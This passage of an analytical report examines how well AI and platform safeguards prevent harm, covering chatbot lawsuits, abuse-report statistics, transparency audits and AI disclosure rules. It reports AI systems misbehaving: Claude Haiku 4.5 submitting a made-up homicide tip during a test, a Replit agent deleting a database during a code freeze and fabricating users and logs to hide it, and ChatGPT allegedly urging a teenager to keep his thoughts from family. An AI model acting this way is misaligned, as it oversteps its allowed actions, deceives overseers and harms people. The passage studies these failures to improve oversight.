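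The threshold was sensible for cleaning training data, since losing a million innocent pictures out of billions does a model almost no harm, and Amazon removed all possible matches before training. But it was a very poor way to decide what to send to a clearinghouse, where each report may take up somebody's time. Amazon's AI division went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC for its ambiguous form and Amazon for flooding the clearinghouse with reports. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system, but that companies decide how much detail to supply, and that Amazon had left out even the files and their hashes.

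NCMEC has since broken down the other AI-related reports for 2025:

| What the reports describe | Number |
|---|---:|
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
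| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, less than the 400,000 left after subtracting Amazon's. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Only the 7,000 clearly match what most readers of the original headline had in mind. The 30,000 attempts are closer to what an AI company might call misuse it stopped, but the category doesn't show whether the attempts failed.

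Pfefferkorn concluded from the Amazon revelation that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". That now looks too reassuring, because NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. Counts based on the checkbox were far too high for one company and too low for others.

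The increase was also real, though much smaller than the headline totals suggest. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, AI-related reports rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2025. Amazon's AI division also sent 30,759 reports in 2024, and if that year's AI-related total included all of them, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. Some of that growth may come from companies looking harder, so it doesn't measure how much abuse increased.

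Anthropic avoids some of this ambiguity by splitting its reports by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of its 15,079 reports came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, and the remaining 254 are not accounted for in the published categories. A hash match here usually means a user uploaded a known image, so most of the reports are not about images that Claude made. The total can't be compared directly with the 613 for the first half of 2025, because Anthropic then counted pieces of content instead of reports, and one report may cover several pieces.

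### The case for publishing threat reports

The best reason for companies to publish cases, even when they can't show how much harm they prevented, is that other people can use the information. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI shared a tip about its own platform. It found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators who study the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam centre began with a lead from WhatsApp. In each case, one organisation could see part of the operation that another couldn't.

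The technical details in these reports may be less useful than they used to be. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report had AI agents that checked whether security products could detect their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Against an attacker like that, a published description of a malware file goes out of date very quickly. Descriptions of how a group works should stay useful longer, since changing a whole operation is harder than changing a file.

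Publication might also deter some people. Anthropic named the French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company that sold election manipulation, and firms with clients and a public address have more to lose from exposure than anonymous criminals. The report gives no evidence that naming them changed anyone's behaviour. Bouwman and colleagues raised doubts about the deterrent effect of technical indicators, not of naming firms.

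Attackers may also read these reports. In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some details of the agents and techniques. It also published only a small sample of the methods that rival companies had used to extract Claude's reasoning. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to leave out a working method, and it may be a reason to leave out a particular weakness the company hasn't fixed. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of operations in each category that the company caught before any known harm, since an attacker could do little with that number.

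Such evidence is scarce well beyond one company. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Even Anthropic's figure of nine refusals out of ten for the Iranian malware developer is unclear, because it could be a rate or a count of exactly ten requests.

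## Cases in which a safeguard fired and harm followed

Companies choose which cases go into their threat reports. Lawsuits and news stories reveal other cases, usually because someone was harmed, and can include details from a person's records that no transparency report would. With enough detail, readers can follow a single case from the first flag to the outcome.

### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

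Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports their allegations that OpenAI designed the chatbot defectively, and that the chatbot made their son dependent on it and encouraged his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

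The case is still in progress. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with eleven others against the company and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The figures below come from the two sides' filings, not from court findings.

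The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The systems also recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded, but gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of 0%.

The parents allege that OpenAI detected the danger many times and did not step in. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that the company uses its technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

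In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both figures could be accurate, because the parents are counting detections and OpenAI is counting warnings. The counts could also overlap if the 377 messages include ChatGPT's replies, since a proper answer about self-harm, such as telling him to get help, can also trigger a flag.

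The flags gave OpenAI 23 chances to act, counting only scores above 90%, or 181, counting all those above 50%. We can't tell from these counts whether OpenAI could have prevented his death, because we don't know what he would have done if it had ended the conversations or alerted an adult. He might have accepted help, or he might have turned to another chatbot or to none.

The count of 100 warnings doesn't show whether he took in any of them, or what else ChatGPT told him. His parents allege that in other replies it encouraged him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The count includes a warning even if the next reply undermined it. His death doesn't prove that all the warnings were useless, since one of them may have helped him on an earlier day. Trials can estimate how warnings affect groups of people, but not how they affected one teenager.

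OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death depends on what would have happened if he had never used it, while the parents' complaint about the flags depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had acted on them. A timely intervention might have saved someone who had been at risk for years, even if that person would have died without ever using a chatbot. OpenAI could therefore be right that ChatGPT did not cause the death, which the parents also dispute, and wrong about whether acting on the flags would have prevented it.

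A dashboard of weekly totals would probably have shown nothing unusual. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to a petition on file with San Francisco Superior Court. If one user in 10,000 triggered a single self-harm flag each week, the weekly total would be 70,000, and nobody would notice one user going from three flags to 20 unless they counted flags for each user. A chart of crisis messages shown would have included the 100 or more he received, and the safeguard would have appeared to be in frequent use and working well.

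Testing can have the same blind spot. The parents allege that OpenAI checked the model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They infer this from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which is weaker evidence than a record of the original tests. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a statement about where its systems "can fall short". The company planned to refine how it blocks content and make emergency services easier to reach.

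### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier but had not told the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violence, had detected her account.

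| When | What happened | What a dashboard would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Automated systems flagged the account, and OpenAI reviewed it and banned it | One detection and one ban |
| After the ban | She used ChatGPT through a second account | Nothing about a banned user returning |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting | Nothing |
| After police named her | OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police | One more account found |

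*The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) describes a debate among OpenAI employees, some of whom thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and wanted to alert Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before contacting police, and the company concluded that the messages did not meet that standard.

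Seven families who sued in April 2026 allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). If so, the flag doesn't necessarily contradict the decision not to refer the account. A category with that name can cover many kinds of message, including fiction and idle talk, while the policy required a plan that was both believable and close to being carried out. The label therefore can't show whether the reviewers made the right decision. Somebody outside the company would have to read the messages to judge that. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said the company would not give them to the province.

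Whatever threshold a company sets for calling the police, it will miss some dangerous people and report some harmless ones. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the account holders will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company might refer 100 accounts to the police, including two of the five. With a looser one, it might refer 2,000, including four. It would then report two more future attackers, along with 1,898 more people who would never have attacked anyone. The looser threshold could still be the better choice when the harm is a mass shooting, but police would need enough staff to look into the reports, and they would visit some innocent people because of a story they were writing.

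Giansante objects to companies making this choice alone. She points out that Canadian law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and health professionals to report some dangerous patients, but that AI companies had no comparable duty.

Within weeks, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to prioritize finding the most dangerous offenders, and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). It also promised stronger procedures for contacting police when a conversation reaches "an imminent and credible risk".

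That wording is very close to the old threshold. "Risk" is broader than "planning", but that change doesn't explain why staff would now decide differently. OpenAI nevertheless told the Canadian government that, under changes it had already made, it would report the same exchanges to the police. In May, Giansante wrote that the company had not yet provided its plan for meeting its commitments.

In most published figures, the June ban would count as a success. Ban totals count the bans a company makes, and later events don't reduce them. If OpenAI had caught the second account before the shooting, its total would have risen by one. Banned users who return without being found leave the total unchanged. To learn how well bans work, the company would need to estimate how many banned people come back, including those it hasn't found.

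It is also unclear how much the second account mattered. A ban can stop someone from using ChatGPT, but it doesn't remove their gun or alert others that they may be dangerous. If the attacker didn't need ChatGPT to carry out the shooting, even a ban the attacker couldn't evade would have made no difference, and the decision not to call the police mattered more.

British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September over that decision. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the government's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". The claim is plausible, but it is much easier to show that a call could have prevented the shooting than that it would have. The police would have had to take a report about chatbot messages seriously, find a lawful way to intervene, and achieve something that lasted eight months, such as removing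 weapons from the home. When Giansante wrote, the authorities were still investigating the attacker's access to weapons there and the mental health support available to her. Their findings would be better evidence about the effect of a call than anything in OpenAI's logs.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In a third case, Anthropic's safeguards failed and very little harm followed. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model thought up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the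 website contained no description.

Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic had told the model not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. Even an instruction against submitting forms would have worked more like a warning than a block, because the model could still have submitted one. Software that blocked all form submissions during the test would have stopped the tip whatever the model decided.

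The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company took nine more days to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

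Any prevention was therefore due to the recipient's spam filter, which could keep the tip from detectives without identifying it as false or AI-written. An equally vague message from a real witness might also have gone to spam, so this one lucky result is poor evidence that the filter protects murder investigations.

How much harm the filter prevented depends on what detectives would have done with the tip. They might have spent days looking for the person it described, or raised the hopes of the victim's family. They might also have seen at once that it was too vague to use, and then the filter would have saved them only a minute of reading. The detectives' judgment was a second safeguard, like the bank's payment check behind the chatbot's refusal, and nobody knows whether it would have worked.

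Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of incident, including this one, and says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the false tip. But the impact was small because of something the police had set up, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's own controls worked. A company that grades incidents by impact will rate the same action as minor or serious depending on whether the recipient has a good filter.

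The case also shows that recording an incident is different from detecting it. Anthropic's logs contained the tip from the first night, but a dashboard of detected incidents would have shown none until someone went through the logs more than two months later. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This block should prevent similar tips from those tests while it lasts, but it doesn't apply to customers who give the same model access to the web.

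### How researchers judged 40 of 52 incidents preventable

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models, dating from March 2016 (Microsoft's Tay chatbot) to January 2026. They judged that layered safeguards around the model could have fully prevented 40 of them (77%) and reduced the harm in another 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals.

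The researchers considered filters on a model's inputs and outputs, permission checks on the tools it uses, monitors that follow its actions, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. For each incident, they used the public record to judge whether these layers together could have blocked or contained the failure. They didn't rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place, so the 40 are judgements, not test results.

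Some of these judgements are easy to accept. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide what it had done. If the system had required a person to approve any deletion, the agent could not have deleted the database on its own. Checking the agent's work afterwards could have exposed the false logs but not prevented the deletion. Ng and colleagues make this distinction in a separate audit of 32 cases in which an AI system wrongly reported that it had finished a task properly.

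Judgements about filters are much less secure, because a researcher who already knows the text of an attack can easily imagine a rule that would catch it. The people running the system would have had to choose a rule without knowing the text, and one broad enough to catch the attack might also have blocked thousands of ordinary requests. The survey's totals don't account for such false positives. A company could have "fully prevented" many of the 40 incidents by switching off its product, so it matters how much ordinary use each safeguard would have blocked.

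The researchers also assume that the safeguards work. They count an incident as preventable if a *functional* layer could have stopped it, but real layers are sometimes misconfigured. In a disputed case they mention, Amazon engineers reportedly let the company's Kiro agent delete and rebuild part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls instead of AI. If Amazon is right, a safeguard of the recommended kind was already in place but had been set up wrongly. Suppose each of the 40 incidents depended on a single layer, and such layers worked 70% of the time in practice. They would then have prevented about 28 incidents.

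Some of the three earlier cases would be harder to classify this way than others. The false tip is simple to classify because a block on submitting forms would have stopped it. For Tumbler Ridge, a researcher could point to two layers, detecting returning users and referring the case to police. OpenAI already had the first, and it failed. Whether the second would have worked depends on what the police would have done. In the Raine case, calling the death preventable would mean answering a question the two sides are still disputing in court.

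Ng and colleagues wrote the paper to argue that developers should put more effort into safeguards around models and rely less on training, and their own coding of the incidents supports that argument. They published their decision on each incident so others can check it, but they don't report how often independent coders agreed. They claim to show a "recurring architectural pattern", not causal proof for every incident. As evidence of a pattern, the survey is useful because it identifies places where many systems lacked an obvious barrier, and a developer can add one without knowing exactly how much harm it will prevent.

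### Failures without a denominator

One case is enough to prove that a particular stage can fail. A single failed ban shows that a ban may not keep a dangerous person off ChatGPT, however many other bans succeed. Engineers can often use such a case to repair the stage that failed.

But even a long list of cases can't show how often a stage fails. Suppose two chatbot companies each face three lawsuits over deaths that followed a flag. The first has flagged 300 people in danger and the second 300,000. The first company's known failure rate is one in 100 and the second's is one in 100,000, although the news coverage might be identical. The 52 incidents have the same problem because all of them are failures. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, researchers usually have no incident to collect.

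The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many such failures there have been. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 complaints in September, after seven families sued in April. With British Columbia's suit, that makes 38 lawsuits about one shooting. Other failures lead to none, perhaps because nobody has connected the harm with a chatbot, or because the only evidence is in a log that no one has read.

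Cases in which a safeguard worked are even harder to find. A teenager who follows a chatbot's advice and talks to a parent has no reason to sue, and the company may never learn what happened. If police visit someone after a referral and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended to hurt anyone.

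## What audits and regulators check

Lawsuits and news stories reveal a safeguard's failures only after something has gone wrong. Auditors and regulators can examine the safeguard earlier and look at its successes as well as its failures, but the value of a good audit result depends on what the auditor checked.

An auditor could check the chatbot company's 10,000 fraud flags in three ways. She could recount the flags in the log to confirm the total. She could ask reviewers to label a sample, to find out whether the figure measures fraud attempts, as the dashboard implies. Or she could look for evidence that the safeguard reduced bank customers' losses. The company could pass the recount even if most of the flags were wrong, and it could do well on both the recount and the labelling even if every blocked fraudster moved to another chatbot.

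### The 2019 review of Facebook's metrics

Facebook asked a group of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance whether its published figures were accurate and meaningful, and the group reported in 2019. Plumb's summary of the findings for Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, says the experts considered prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate reasonable measures of violations. They also thought the company's system for checking its reviewers' decisions was well designed, "if executed as described".

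The experts assessed the method Facebook described but did not check whether the company followed it. In its response to their recommendations, Facebook explained that they had received confidential details of how staff sampled and labelled posts, and could question the engineers, but did not audit the data behind the figures. They could therefore have missed a mistake in the totals, and they were not asked whether moderation had made anyone safer.

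One of the experts' 15 recommendations was that Facebook publish how often its decisions were correct. Facebook replied that a correct decision is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about some posts. Davy finds this unconvincing because the company already used such measures internally. The difficulty is real, but Facebook could have published the figure along with how often its reviewers disagreed.

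Meta published its first precision figures in December 2025, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. It also reported the same mistakes as a share of all content produced, fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces. This second ratio would look good for almost any moderation system. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so even if every removal had been a mistake, the ratio would have been below one in 100.

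The experts also wanted Facebook to report the content it acted on as a share of all violating content, which is close to recall. Facebook answered that it sampled views, not posts, and couldn't reliably convert one into the other. If it sampled one view in a million, a hateful post with a million views would appear in the sample about once. A post with ten views would have a one in 100,000 chance of appearing. Each one that did would have to represent 100,000 similar posts, so a single such post could greatly change the estimate. Posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them could never appear at all. These are sound reasons not to use the existing sample, but they don't apply to a separate sample of posts, an idea Facebook considered interesting but not a priority.

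Another recommendation was to explore how prevalence relates to real-world harm. Facebook supported research on the subject but did not believe it could establish such a relationship in its enforcement report. A fall in prevalence, as Facebook measured it, was therefore not an estimate of harm prevented.

A review of methods can also go out of date. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, users may have seen about as much of this content as before, and the earlier figures were probably too low.

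### Recounting the published totals

Meta later asked certified public accountants to review its management's statement about the figures for the last quarter of 2021. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, objects that neither the statement nor the accountants' letter describes any specific controls that were examined, and that both documents have the same date. The lack of detail is the bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell from the letter what the accountants checked. The matching dates prove little, since accountants may work for weeks before signing.

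Grimm, an independent researcher and former Facebook software engineer, devised a check that needs no access to a company's systems. He looks for figures that have been published twice and compares them. For some platforms, he compared the number of child-abuse reports they said they had sent to the CyberTipline with the number the clearinghouse said it had received. For others, he compared successive versions of the same data file.

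Grimm got the idea for his test by accident, when he opened the wrong file from Meta and his results no longer matched. Of the 2,633 figures that appeared in both the second-quarter and third-quarter files for 2022, 113 had changed, and 77 of those dated back to the last quarter of 2020. Of the 16 platforms Grimm surveyed, 11 published figures on content moderation, and eight of those had figures he could test. Four passed, and Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok failed.

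Grimm found substantial differences between seven successive pairs of Meta's quarterly files, some in figures up to two years old. He treats every difference as an error, which is slightly too strong, because a company that finds a mistake should correct it and the newer figure may be right. Still, anyone who had quoted the earlier numbers might never have learned that they had changed.

Agreement between two figures is weaker evidence than disagreement. Amazon's million false reports of abuse material could have matched the clearinghouse's records, because both would have counted the same reports. The match would have confirmed that Amazon sent the reports, but not that they contained what their label suggested.

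### What European transparency reports now contain

Davy argues that the Digital Services Act requires the wrong figures, with many activity counts and almost no judged measures. For example, counts alone couldn't explain why Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content jumped to 66.6 million. He compares such counts with police statistics, which leave out crimes that nobody reports. Criminologists have to survey victims to learn about those crimes, but a platform can sample its own content.

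He traces the choice of figures to a 2020 public consultation, in which the European Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports already contained. The list it used was very similar to the one that later became law. The law therefore mostly requires companies to publish the kinds of figures they had been publishing voluntarily.

The exception Davy mentions, a requirement for "indicators of accuracy" of automated moderation, has since become more demanding. New official templates require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use them, which cover the second half of 2025. These are the overall figures the platforms gave:

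| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Because most posts are harmless, a system can miss 48% of violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%.

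The recall column seems to supply what activity counts leave out, but it can't support a ranking. The three measures together imply what share of the items in each platform's calculation were violations:

Share violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the number of mistakes per violation, counting both misses and false positives. If each platform calculated its three figures from a single set of items, about 1% of YouTube's items were violations, compared with about 96% of TikTok's. An ordinary sample of posts would contain few violations, so TikTok probably used content already under suspicion. Its recall of 93.8% would then be a share of the violations in that set, not of all violations on TikTok.

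YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. This is hard to believe, since YouTube reported 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in six months. It may have defined caught or missed violations very differently from the other platforms.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions. If 6% of its flags were wrong and it missed 5% of violations, at most 11% of its decisions could have been mistakes, but its reported accuracy implies that 16% were. A regulator could find this inconsistency without asking Snapchat for any data.

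The activity counts have problems too. The totals in the reports should match those in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service:

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
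| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

X's report was among the best of the eight for quality, but its database records were the worst. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the records.

In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed the new format partly because it makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Such comparisons are unreliable while one platform's total can differ more than a hundredfold between two official sources. The Commission also hoped the common format would help people find mismatches, and it has already done so.

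### Independent audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that an auditor whose opinion isn't positive must recommend specific measures. The Act requires platforms' measures against systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, to be "effective", so auditors have a legal reason to ask whether those measures work.

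Auditors and regulators have had little evidence to work with. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* notes that civil society groups found that the platforms' first risk assessments lacked robust data on safeguards. Davy finds that the first audits did not really address how to measure whether moderation works. After the second round of assessments, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* still called on platforms to publish measurable indicators so that outsiders could verify how the platforms' safeguards affect elections and public debate.

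An official EU report on systemic risks was more positive. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, it concluded that the platforms' measures were proving effective, and highlighted automated detection, better moderation and better screening of content for minors. To show that these measures were effective, the platforms would also need evidence that users came to less harm than they would have without them.

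Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical, including on matters the Commission was already investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, but other auditors may well conclude that they will lose clients if they are critical.

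None of these checks measured how much harm a safeguard prevented:

| Check | Were the totals right? | Did the figures measure what they claimed? | Did the safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's expert review | Not checked | Broadly yes, if staff followed the method | Not checked |
| Meta's accountants | Reviewed, but to an unclear extent | Unclear | Not checked |
| Grimm's comparison | Four of eight platforms failed | Not checked | Not checked |
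| Trujillo and colleagues | Large mismatches on several platforms | Doubtful for several platforms | Not checked |
| Audits under the Act | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Part of the legal duty, but with little data |

### Scam advertisements and a test known in advance

Regulators sometimes run their own tests instead of relying on company figures. These tests work less well if the company knows about them in advance. Reuters reporter Horwitz (2025) described internal Meta documents about scam advertisements in Japan, where the company feared that the government would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams.

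Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually, staff found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the rules Meta feared.

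Meta then used the tactic in other countries. Reuters quotes a document about a large set of search terms for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, which hid those it had already blocked. It re-checked every advertisement that appeared in a search.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the scam advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

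Stone is right that each deletion removed a real advertisement, and this probably spared some people a scam. But the search results could improve far more than the platform. If there were 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords found 500 of them, deleting 450 of those would reduce the scams in the search results by 90% but the total by only 4.5%. The searches may have been a fair guide to the rest of the platform before the clean-up, but they no longer were afterwards, because staff had worked hardest on the advertisements that regulators could see.

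The same thing can happen with any test whose contents a company knows. If it trains its chatbot's filter on the exact prompts an inspector uses, it will get a better score even if the filter is no better at catching new ones. Regulators can make this harder by drawing random samples or writing new searches each time.

The fall in user reports is also weak evidence that scams have declined. According to a 2023 document that Horwitz describes, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages. People who get no response may stop reporting, so reports can fall even if scams are as common as before.

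The documents also contain unusually direct evidence of displacement. After Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta found that scam advertisements fell there, but its systems showed more of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries. In Meta's tests, compulsory verification cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. A regulator in Taiwan could correctly report that the rule had worked there, but the worldwide reduction would be smaller.

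### What AI laws ask companies to show

AI companies face newer disclosure rules, which mostly concern the gravest dangers. California's SB 53 covers risks such as an AI model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the fraud in the chatbot example would fall outside it. The main requirements about safeguards, as they stand in December 2026, are these:

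| Rule | What companies must show about safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summaries of their assessments when they release new models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and reports of serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
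| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act |

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for identifying dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise of a measured result.

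The EU code goes further in some respects. It expects safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them, and it generally expects companies to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models. But much of the evidence goes to the AI Office, so the public can't easily judge it. None of the three rules requires a company to estimate how much harm its safeguards prevented.

### How specific the companies' frameworks are

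Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria on safeguards follow an "if-then" rule, under which a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability must have safeguards of matching strength. Several companies describe the level of dangerous ability in some detail, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. But Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a measurable level for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its rules).

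No company offered proof that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own stated standard, and the highest score on that criterion was 25%. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, described having outsiders verify that their safeguards meet the standard, and both kept the discretion to decide whether to do so. A published jailbreak rate would still be only a test result, but outsiders could use it to tell whether a company had missed its target.

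The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so a company with good safeguards but a short policy would score badly, while one that made detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third.

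Other assessments rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies did outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The finding about missing safeguard thresholds is more reliable than the ranking because readers can check it in the 12 documents.

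### An outside test of OpenAI's safeguards

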